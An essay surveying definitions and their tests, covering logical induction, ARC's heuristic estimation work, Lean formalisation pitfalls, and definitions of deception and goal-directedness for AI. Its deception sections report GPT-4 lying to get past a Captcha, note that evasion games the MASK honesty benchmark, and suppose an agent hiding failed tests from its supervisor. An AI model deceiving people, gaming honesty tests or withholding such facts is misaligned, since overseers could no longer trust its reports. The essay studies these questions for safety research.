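Ordinary probability theory assigns every mathematical statement a probability of 0 or 1, since each is either true or false in the intended structure. This doesn't help someone who wonders whether the trillionth digit of π is a 7 but has no time to calculate it, and who should presumably say 10%. Researchers who wanted a theory of these probabilities had drawn up a long list of desiderata. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should come to add up to 1 over time. The reasoner should also notice statistical patterns, be well calibrated, and never become certain that a statement is false if it is consistent with everything provable.

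*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) replaces most of this list with a single criterion. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets new prices every day while a theorem prover gradually proves more statements. A trader is an efficient program that buys and sells shares based on the prices. It exploits the market if, across the outcomes the theorem prover has not yet ruled out, its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader exploits the market.

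Several desiderata follow quickly. Suppose the prices of a statement and its negation kept adding up to 90 cents. A trader could buy one share of each every day and gain 10 cents without risk, because exactly one of the two is worth a dollar. So the sum has to approach a dollar. Or suppose the market kept charging 15 cents for statements that a particular digit of π is a 7, where each digit is too remote for any efficient program to predict. A trader who sold these shares in small amounts would make about 5 cents a share on average, so the price has to fall towards 10 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) makes the general argument that a trader could profit from any pattern that an efficient method can identify and the prices don't reflect.

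The criterion does not mention digits or calibration, just as Shannon's requirements for a measure of uncertainty do not mention the logarithm, which he derived from them by proof. It also treats every efficient trader as a test case, as Goldwasser and Micali's definitions treat attackers, so someone can accept it before knowing which probabilities it leads to.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that logical inductors exist, by describing an algorithm that considers more and more traders and chooses prices at which they can't gain much. This requires that traders adjust their orders continuously as prices change. If a trader abruptly switched from buying to selling at 50 cents, the market might have no safe price to set. A trader who switches gradually stops trading at some price in between, and the market can choose that one. (With many traders and many statements, one needs a fixed-point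 theorem to show that suitable prices exist.)

But the criterion barely constrains prices on any particular day. A proof in *Logical Induction* uses the fact that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. A logical inductor could therefore set absurd prices for a million days. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Some of the original desiderata do not follow from the criterion, including that a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a true general claim should approach certainty about it. The criterion also does not specify how to reason about what would be the case if a false mathematical statement were true, which some decision theories require. Logical induction describes what a reasoner should achieve in the long run, but someone who needs a good estimate today still needs another method.

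### The search for a heuristic estimator

The nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate properties of AI systems that nobody can prove, such as how often a neural network will fail catastrophically. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a kind of estimate that mathematicians already make.

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, the probability that both are prime is about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for all x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs. But the two events are connected. For example, x + 2 is odd whenever x is. Accounting for the known connections raises the estimate by about 32%, to about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169. Assuming independence also gives about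 6,250 pairs of primes x and x + 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A heuristic argument can be reasonable and still fail when somebody points out a connection.

A heuristic estimator would be an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Christiano and colleagues proposed six desiderata:

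- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- For any proof that X is at least zero, some corresponding argument keeps the estimate of X at or above zero, whatever other arguments the program receives.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
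- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

They left out the natural-sounding condition that a further argument should never make the estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. If we learn that A is 1, we should raise our estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and our estimate is now off by 2 instead of 1.

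Christiano and colleagues knew of no program that met all six desiderata, but they had not yet stated a precise problem. They marked the conditions about irrelevant arguments and unrelated quantities as informal. Applying them requires already knowing when an argument is relevant and when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related, which is what a theory of heuristic arguments is supposed to explain. Meno's last definition has the same flaw, since it explains virtue through justice.

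They also proposed test cases, each consisting of an informal argument that mathematicians find convincing and the estimate it supports. A good program should accept a formal version of the argument and then keep roughly the same estimate, even if somebody adds misleading arguments. The tests don't require a definition of "spurious argument", because anything that greatly changes a well-supported estimate is probably spurious. However, a program could pass any finite set of such tests by storing the answers, so Christiano and colleagues planned to hold out a large private set of cases. They didn't think logical induction solved the problem, because a logical inductor that noticed the argument about twin primes would not immediately revise its probabilities. It would only learn gradually that such arguments tend to predict well.

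ARC then looked for more precise statements. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the desideratum that a program should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimate will be 3 too low, it should already have added 3. The paper explored several formal versions of this idea. It was hard to check whether a given program satisfied the most appealing versions, and the paper found obstacles to satisfying one that is easier to check.

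The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned to a conjecture instead. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. ARC tried to make this precise for circuits, which are networks of simple operations on bits. Its first version concerned circuits whose single output bit is 1 for every input. According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checker that accepts any such circuit when given suitable advice of moderate length, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The advice is meant to be the reason for the coincidence.

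This version had two faults. Many natural kinds of random circuit give the same output for every input, so there is no coincidence to explain. Also, a checker can run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if it always gets a 1, without using any advice. The second version used circuits that have n output bits and never output all zeros. Sampling a few inputs no longer works there, but the random circuits were still not random enough.

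The current version uses reversible circuits, whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, so the chance of getting none is roughly e^−1024.

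This version is precise enough for others to prove things about it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, for example, shows that with a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. But ARC is not committed to this wording, and it thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons. It also suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics. ARC mainly wants a particular checker that works by recognising explanations, and even a proof of the conjecture might not provide one.

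By spring 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had moved to a measurable goal. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the matching sampling principle. The principle is the claim that for any type of network and any desired precision, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than sampling does, and has launched a public contest to improve such algorithms. This part of the work is now a crisp task because anyone can compare an entry's error and running time with those of sampling.

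The word "mechanistic" still has no clear definition. ARC usually explains it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose we score each whole number up to 2³⁰ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want the average score. We check 1,000 random numbers, and their scores add up to 30. Sampling estimates the average as 30/1,000, or 0.03. A mechanistic estimator treats the unchecked scores as averaging zero unless there is a reason to think otherwise, so its estimate is 30/2³⁰, or about 0.00000003. The two methods are easy to tell apart here, but a long list of similar examples would not tell us how to classify a complicated new algorithm.

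*Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. This definition would be enough only if every estimator that beat sampling counted as mechanistic, but ARC's explanation of "mechanistic" rules out some methods however well they perform. An estimator for trained networks would also have to account for the structure that training gives them and that random networks lack, and ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. The related aim of detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons has not been stated as a precise conjecture.

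### Testing definitions in Lean

Logicians have defined proof so exactly that a computer can check one. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. It doesn't check that the definitions people write in it fit their names. An example on Lean Zulip (2024), a discussion forum for Lean users, defines "GoldbachConjecture" as the statement that 1 + 1 = 2. Lean accepts a one-line proof of this, but the real conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

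Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a less obvious example. It states Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is worse, since Lean will accept the proof.

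Mathematicians guard against wrong definitions by proving facts that should be true if the definition is right. In 2022 a team finished the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which used Lean to check a difficult theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. The theorem concludes that certain groups, written Ext, are zero. Commelin and Topaz (2023) point out in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* that a malicious team could have defined Ext as zero in all cases, making the theorem trivial. The team therefore added a folder of examples, including a proof that one particular Ext group is the group of integers modulo n. This rules out the malicious definition, though other wrong definitions could pass the same test.

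Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* describes proofs that Lean's real numbers form an ordered field in which every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and that any two such fields match each other in exactly one way. These facts settle the definition completely, apart from the names of the numbers. Most objects have no such description, so Commelin and Topaz usually rely on a check they compare to the duck test. If an object behaves in all the expected ways, the best explanation is that its definition is right. The examples are also far shorter than the thousands of definitions behind the theorem, so a mathematician who knows little about Lean can read them.

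An expected fact can be hard to prove. When Buzzard, Hughes and colleagues (*Schemes in Lean*, 2021) first used the proof assistant Lean to define schemes, which are central to modern algebraic geometry, computer scientists were sceptical of the untested definition. The team decided to prove that affine schemes, the pieces from which all schemes are built, are themselves schemes. They ran into serious technical trouble proving this seemingly trivial fact, because textbooks treat certain rings as equal when they merely have the same structure, and Lean does not.

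Some formal definitions deliberately depart from ordinary mathematics. Gusakov, Nelson and Watt (2025) note in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* that Mathlib, Lean's main library, defines the inverse of 0 as 0. Users can then write 1/x without first proving that x isn't 0. Carnap's *piscis* likewise departs from ordinary usage for a purpose.

A definition can also be wrong for years without making any theorem false. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each of its points, except perhaps at edges and corners. Mathlib let users choose, under rather weak conditions, the region a manifold should resemble. In Lean Zulip's *Fixing the definition of models with corners*, one participant called this definition wrong, and another noted that it seemed to allow a snowflake with a fractal boundary. Sébastien Gouëzel was not convinced that much needed to change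 and asked for a theorem for which it mattered.

Gouëzel later supplied a reason himself. The distance between two points of a manifold is often measured by the shortest path within it, and points that were close before should still be close by this measure. This fails for a comb whose teeth are one unit long and crowd together towards one particular tooth. The tips of the other teeth get arbitrarily close to the tip of that tooth, but any path between two tips has to run the length of both teeth, about two units. The old definition allowed such a comb, so the expected theorem about distances was false. Requiring the region to be convex excludes the comb and the snowflake and keeps the standard real examples. One participant was reluctant because the change also excludes some complex manifolds with boundary, but Mathlib has since adopted the requirement. Everything people had proved with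 the old definition was correct, and the problem appeared only when someone wanted a theorem that needed a stronger condition.

These tests have become more important now that AI systems write so much Lean code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, found that many of the informal and formal versions differed in subtle or significant ways. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture of Lech that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise,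 but someone who heard only that the proof was "checked in Lean" could easily think that Lean had verified the proof of the conjecture itself.

Definitions go wrong in smaller problems too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), which studies test sets for AI provers, describes a problem that asks for an indefinite integral, which is a function with a given derivative. The Lean version uses the library's symbol for a definite integral, which is a number. Commelin and Topaz thought in 2023 that such accidents rarely made a theorem trivial, because an honest human writing a proof has the intended objects in mind. We can't assume this of an AI system rewarded in training for proofs that Lean accepts, so it is safer for someone else to choose the expected facts.

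The classification of finite simple groups shows how hard it can be to check a theorem's definitions. The theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. When the company Axiom announced a Lean proof in October 2026, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully, and considered the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right. This is reasonable for omissions, because if a faulty definition left a real sporadic group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would reject any proof. But if a faulty definition added something extra, every finite simple group would still be on the list, so the proof would not reveal the error.

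The sporadic groups allow a better test. Mathematicians know how many elements each one has, and each is the only finite simple group with that number. So if someone proves in Lean that a group defined there is simple and has the right number of elements, the definition must be correct.

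## What must a definition of deception get right?

No single property identifies deception the way the number of elements identifies a sporadic group, so philosophers have tested definitions of deception mainly on cases. The dictionary definition, "To cause to believe what is false", is too broad if a weather forecaster's honest mistake shouldn't count as deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a narrower definition as the traditional one: to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

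### The traditional definition and its cases

Suppose Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday. She tells Paul so, and he believes her. Under the traditional definition she has not deceived him, since she believed what she said. Many philosophers agree and say she only misled him. Others, including Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, hold that people can deceive by mistake.

A person can deceive someone by telling the truth. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with Valentino last night. If John concludes that she hasn't seen him, she has deceived John without lying. Philosophers call such a statement a palter. In an old joke, Pavel tells the distrustful Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, which is true, so that Trofim will think he is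 going to Minsk. Trofim sees through this double bluff, but if he had fallen for it, Pavel would have deceived him by telling him where he was really going. The traditional definition handles both cases, but a definition that required a false statement would not.

"Deceive" is a success verb, unlike "lie". If Sophie tells Nicole that she has no homework and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has lied but has deceived nobody. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his guards that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks this is false, but Gris happens to be there and the guards catch him. Ibbieta lied but did not deceive the guards about where Gris was, because their resulting belief was true.

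Philosophers disagree more about silence. Luca believes that a house has a garage. Sam, who is selling the house, knows that it doesn't and says nothing. The traditional definition does not apply because Luca already had the belief. The most common objection to that definition is that one can also deceive people by causing them to keep a false belief. Chisholm and Feehan go further and include merely allowing them to keep it. Whether this addition is needed depends on what counts as causing. By the but-for test, Sam's silence caused Luca's belief to persist, since Luca would have given it up if Sam had spoken. But the silence of every neighbour who knew there was no garage also caused it to persist by that test.

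Chisholm and Feehan also count it as deception to keep someone from learning a truth, for example by hiding the newspaper page that reports a distant earthquake. Critics reply that this leaves the person ignorant rather than deceived. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. The critics seem right about how people use the word "deceive", though someone supervising an AI system might want to know both when it keeps people from learning truths and when it causes false beliefs.

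If Andrew drugs Ben and thereby makes him believe that there are vampires in England, the traditional definition counts this as deception. Several philosophers disagree, because Ben has no evidence for his belief. They also require that the deceiver bring about the evidence on which the victim relies. On this view, Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that purports to prove that the vampires exist, but not if he gets Ben to read somebody else's. It is plausible that drugging Ben is not deception, but hard to accept that the use of somebody else's book is not. A seller who hands a buyer a surveyor's report that he knows to be wrong has surely deceived the buyer, even though the surveyor wrote it.

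In van Fraassen's example of deception, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Thomas Carson therefore requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim, rather than that he believe it is false. This change could matter for language models, which can make confident claims about questions they answer inconsistently when asked again.

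### Lies that nobody is meant to believe

Traditionally, to lie is to make a statement that one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Carson's counterexample is a student who cheated in an exam and knows that the dean punishes only those who confess, so he denies cheating. He doesn't intend the dean to believe him, but Carson still considers the denial a lie.

Carson drops the intention to deceive from his definition of lying and requires instead that the speaker warrant the statement, or roughly, promise that it is true. Critics answer that a speaker cannot promise this to a listener who already knows the statement is false, in which case Carson's definition excludes the lying student in his own example. Andreas Stokke defines lying as asserting what one believes false, where to assert something is to propose that everyone in the conversation accept it. But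 people can accept something as a pretence. Two party guests may keep talking about "the man drinking a martini" when both know that his drink isn't a martini, and it is doubtful that they are asserting that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses seventeen definitions of lying and seven of deception, none of which everybody accepts.

The student's case is easier for the traditional definition of deception, since the dean ends up with no false belief. Together with Mary's palter, it shows that lying and deception can each occur without the other, so a test for one will miss some cases of the other.

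### Deception without intention

Some female fireflies imitate the courtship flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception, though a firefly presumably intends nothing. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) extends this usage to people by defining human behaviour as deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. This definition still excludes Steffi's honest mistake, because what she said did not have the function of misleading Paul. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, defend a related account, on which deceptive states have the function of causing misinformation.

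"Mislead" is a broader and simpler notion than "deceive", so this definition isn't circular in the way Meno's last one was. The difficult term is "function". A firefly's flash has the function of luring males because ancestors that flashed this way ate better. A remark that somebody makes once has no such history, but the outputs of a trained AI system have something like one, since training strengthened the habits that earned reward.

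Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, give a functional definition for AI. A receiver gets a signal from a sender, forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- The action benefits the sender, or could.
- The action is a rational response to the receiver's belief.
- The receiver's belief doesn't match the sender's own belief.

In their summary, Chen and colleagues describe deception as causing false beliefs, but their third condition allows the receiver's belief to be true. That condition excludes honest error without mentioning intention, since Steffi and Paul believe the same thing. It also implies that Ibbieta deceived his guards, who released him after coming to believe something he didn't believe. The definition still depends on a mental state, so nobody can apply the third condition to a firefly or a language model without first deciding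 what the firefly or the model believes.

The conditions also count some innocent misunderstandings as deception. Suppose Steffi announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul comes because he thinks it is about C. S. Lewis. If Steffi benefits from a larger audience, all three conditions hold. Chen and colleagues have a partial answer, developed to separate deception from hallucination, a model's production of fabricated content. They ask whether the signal becomes more likely when it benefits the sender, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether it influences what the receiver does. Steffi's ambiguous title would fail the first two tests, as would a model that invents references only because it lacks real ones. A model that invents them mainly where they win users' trust would pass. Researchers can run these tests experimentally,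 but only over many outputs, so the results describe a pattern of behaviour and cannot settle whether a particular statement was deceptive.

### Deception as the listener's loss

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measure deception by what it costs the listener. They compare how well the listener does after the conversation with how well the listener would have done on their earlier beliefs:

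Regret = Σₜ E[r(s, a⁰)] − Σₜ E[r(s, aᵗ)].

Here s is the true state of the world, r is the listener's reward, a⁰ is an action chosen on the listener's beliefs before the conversation, and aᵗ is an action chosen on their beliefs at step t. The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. (Abdulhai and colleagues print the two sums in the opposite order, but that would make helpful speakers deceptive and contradicts their own explanation.)

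Suppose Luca needs three bedrooms. Visiting a suitable house is worth 10 to him, and visiting an unsuitable one is worth −5. He thinks there is a 20% chance that Sam's house is suitable, so he expects a visit to be worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 and stays at home. Sam then tells him that the house has three bedrooms when it has two. Luca visits and gets −5 instead of 0, so regret is 0 − (−5) = 5. If Luca had instead put the chance at 50%, he would have visited even without Sam's lie, so regret would be zero.

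That second verdict looks wrong, because Sam lied and Luca believed him. Defining r as the accuracy of Luca's beliefs instead of the value of his visit avoids this problem. But under either version, Sam's regret score would be the same if he had honestly miscounted the bedrooms, because the formula doesn't include what the speaker knew.

To see which version comes closer to ordinary judgement, Abdulhai and colleagues had 50 people rate the deceptiveness of 1,500 interactions on a five-point scale. They then correlated these ratings with regret about the task, regret about beliefs, a combination of the two, and ratings by language models, of which GPT-4's did best:

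| Scenario | Task | Beliefs | Combined | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Beliefs matter more than outcomes in all three scenarios. The combined measure leads partly because its weights were fitted to the data by regression. Even so, a correlation of 0.70 accounts for only about half of the variation in people's ratings, and one of 0.37 for about a seventh.

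A later paper from the same group, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), shows how little such correlations can prove. It proposes "belief misalignment", which measures how much further the listener is from the truth after the conversation than before, divided by the number of remarks the speaker made. If a house has no garage and one remark by the seller raises the buyer's confidence that it has one from 50% to 90%, the score is 0.4. If the remark lowers that confidence to 10%, the score is −0.4. Across 60 dialogues, this measure correlated at 0.79 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

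The same comparison included a measure called deceptive regret, now redefined as the size of the change in the listener's beliefs, whatever its direction. This measure fails as a definition of deception because it gives the honest seller and the dishonest one the same score of 0.4. Its correlation with the ratings over 60 dialogues was still 0.74, presumably because most large changes of belief in those dialogues were for the worse. Testing the definition on a single honest seller therefore reveals a fault that the correlation does not.

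Belief misalignment was useful as a training penalty. A small model trained with this penalty to sell houses scored 0.11 on belief misalignment, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

### Attempts count

*Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023), from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, is about deception that could lead to catastrophe. It defines strategic deception as attempting to "systematically cause a false belief in another entity" to achieve some outcome. For example, an instance of GPT-4 lied to a human worker to get past a Captcha, a test meant to keep out bots. The definition excludes a pathological liar who lies to many people with no consistent aim, and a model that flatters users merely because its training data contained flattery.

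A model that tries to deceive counts as deceptive even if it fails. If its designers had tools that let them read everything it was planning, they would never fall for its deception, but Apollo Research would still call the model deceptive. This is sensible for a safety team, because if deception required success, no system that its overseers caught in time would count as deceptive.

The definition also allows for degrees, since deception can be more or less consistent and well planned. But because it uses "attempting" and "in order to", applying it requires finding out what the model was trying to do, a question the functional account was meant to avoid.

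### A definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome.

In their first example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 100 and the garage is worth 60, so the fire earns Bob 40. If he were certain to get the 100 anyway, leaving the garage alone would earn him 100, which is at least as good as 40, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still earn him nothing. He would still prefer the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

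Two other cases led to refinements. In the first, Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and none of these reasons alone would have been enough. No single outcome passes the test, so Ward and colleagues apply it to sets of outcomes. They require the set to be as small as possible, which excludes the charity's newsletter, an unwanted side effect. In the second, a spy sends signals to lure submarines into minefields. Sometimes a signal doesn't arrive and the submarine wanders into a minefield by chance. The spy wanted this but did not intentionally cause it, so the definition also has to specify the circumstances in which the agent intended an outcome.

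In the full version, the agent follows a policy π, a rule for choosing actions. It intentionally causes the outcomes Y in circumstances W if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed in W as π would have made it],

and no smaller Y or W will do. U is the agent's utility. The expectations come from a causal model, in structural equations, of the world as the agent believes it to be.

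Ward and colleagues adapted this from an earlier definition by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which fails on a recommender system that earns reward for watch time. The system does best when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't influence. The earlier definition implies that the system intends the user to watch only in that case, while the new one implies that it intends this only in the other cases. Ward and colleagues also proved that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model, in a sense adapted from Halpern's. This result supports the new definition better than another successful example would, as the equivalence that Beckers found does for Halpern's own definition.

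The definition handles Sam's lie about the bedrooms correctly. If Luca had been certain to believe there were three bedrooms whatever Sam said, Sam would have done as well by keeping quiet, so Sam intended Luca to believe it. The definition also handles a museum guide who gives a tour in English and knows that one tourist will misunderstand a sentence. Even if the tourist had been certain to misunderstand whatever the guide said, giving the tour would still have been better than staying silent, so the guide did not intend the misunderstanding.

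However, Steffi also intended Paul to believe what she told him, so intention alone doesn't distinguish her from Sam. The difference is that she believed it herself, which means the traditional definition also needs an account of belief.

### Testing for intention

Researchers rarely know what causal model an AI system has, so Ward and colleagues give a second, behavioural definition of intention. Under this definition, a system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when somebody fixes that outcome in advance. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always acts optimally, even after its environment changes, and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

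Researchers applied the behavioural test to two agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. The first agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When the researchers put a coin right in front of it, it still carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been trying to get the coin. The second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its behaviour, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

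GPT-4 passed a similar test. When a user reported a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

The test seemed to fail when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or the added sentence may have led it to give avoiding harm more weight relative to being helpful. As a control, the experimenter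 could name C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If the model still refused, the refusal would not depend on whether the user already knew how to make it. Tests for an intention to deceive would need similar controls, since telling a model that the user already believes a falsehood may change more than the user's belief.

### MASK and the model's own answers

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) addresses the missing account of belief. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, intending that somebody accept it as true. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent.

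Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false answer would be convenient. To establish what the model believes, other prompts ask about the same proposition neutrally, three times, with two more indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A language model judge extracts the value each reply commits the model to, and a program compares them. If the statement under pressure differs from the belief, the model has lied. Comparing the belief with the true answer gives a separate score for accuracy, so a model that sincerely repeats an error is inaccurate but honest. Ten prominent models of early 2025 lied in between 27% and 63% of examples.

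In a check on 150 examples, the automatic verdicts matched those based on human labels 86.4% of the time. Ren and colleagues also keep 500 examples private to detect overfitting, but these test the models rather than the definition of lying.

The test is narrower than the definition because it doesn't check whether the model intends anybody to believe its statement. The prompts are supposed to guarantee this intent by describing realistic situations, such as drafting a press statement. But when a user asks for a misleading press statement, the model isn't trying to fool the user, and it is debatable whether a ghostwriter lies to the eventual readers. For one of the six types of prompt, the test also has no separate question about belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that these prompts supply the facts themselves.

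Ren and colleagues also exclude omissions and do not count evasion as lying. A model that evaded every question under pressure would therefore get a perfect honesty score. This matters to anyone trying to raise that score, including an AI agent.

### The cases side by side

The table shows the results of applying five definitions, as worded, to the cases above. Unless otherwise stated, the deceiver gains if the deception works, and the victim acts on the false belief and loses by doing so. "Functional" refers to the three conditions for AI, "regret" to the version about the listener's task, and "MASK" to the benchmark's test for lies.

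| Case | Traditional | Functional | Regret | Strategic deception | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steffi's honest error | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Mary's true but misleading answer | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sam's silence about the garage | no | if silence is a signal | no | no | no |
| Pavel's double bluff, if it works | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sophie's lie, which Nicole doesn't believe | no | no | no | yes | yes |
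| Ibbieta's accidental truth | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The firefly's flash | no | depends on the firefly's beliefs | yes | if a firefly can attempt things | no verdict |
| Andrew's drug | yes | if a drug is a signal | if a drug is a message | yes | no |
| The student's denial to the dean | no | no | no | no | yes |

Several of these disagreements arise because the definitions serve different purposes. Regret includes Steffi's error because it measures harm to the listener. That suits an engineer who is happy to count the forecaster, but not an investigator who wants to know whether a model is scheming. Sophie's failed lie matters to a safety team looking for attempts to deceive, but it did Nicole no harm. MASK misses Mary and Pavel because it tests for lying, and because a program can easily compare two answers to one question. Working out what John would infer from Valentino's illness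 is much harder to automate.

Other disagreements would remain even if everybody had the same purpose. People who want to report ordinary usage still differ over Andrew's drug. Ibbieta's case shows that the functional conditions don't match the summary of them, which mentions false beliefs, so Chen and colleagues would have to change one or the other.

None of the five definitions clearly includes Sam's silence. Regret is zero because Luca's beliefs didn't change, and MASK covers only statements. Suppose an AI agent notices that its supervisor wrongly thinks some software has passed its tests, and says nothing because it wants the software released. The supervisor would want a definition of deception to cover this. Chisholm and Feehan's clause about allowing a false belief to continue would cover it, but someone would then have to specify which false beliefs the agent must correct, since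 it can't correct them all.

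## Which definitions of goal-directedness pass their tests?

The most obvious definition of goal-directedness fails in almost every case, whereas definitions of deception mostly fail in unusual ones. Economists and AI researchers usually describe goals with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The definition counts a system as goal-directed if it maximises some utility function, meaning that no other behaviour would have scored higher, but every system meets this condition.

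### Any behaviour maximises something

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the problem with a creature that just twitches. We can list its twitches in order, then give a utility of 1 to any history of the world that contains exactly those twitches and 0 to any other history. The creature maximizes this utility function. Similarly, a stone maximizes a utility function that rewards staying where it is.

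The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this observation against a common argument about advanced AI. According to the argument, agents do best if they value things consistently and maximise expected utility, so a highly capable AI will do both and therefore pursue its goals relentlessly. Shah replied that the last step doesn't follow, because the twitching creature also maximises expected utility.

The creature's utility function is an extreme case of overfitting. It contains a full record of the twitches, so nobody can write it down before seeing the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A definition can exclude such functions by penalising complicated ones or by considering only utility functions about something other than the system's own actions, and researchers have tried both.

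### The cat at the mousehole

*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) describes an older tradition in the philosophy of biology that defined goal-directedness without utility functions. In this tradition, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and corrects for disturbances on the way. A falcon can find prey from different starting points, and it changes course when the prey moves. A heat-seeking missile behaves similarly, although it has no mind.

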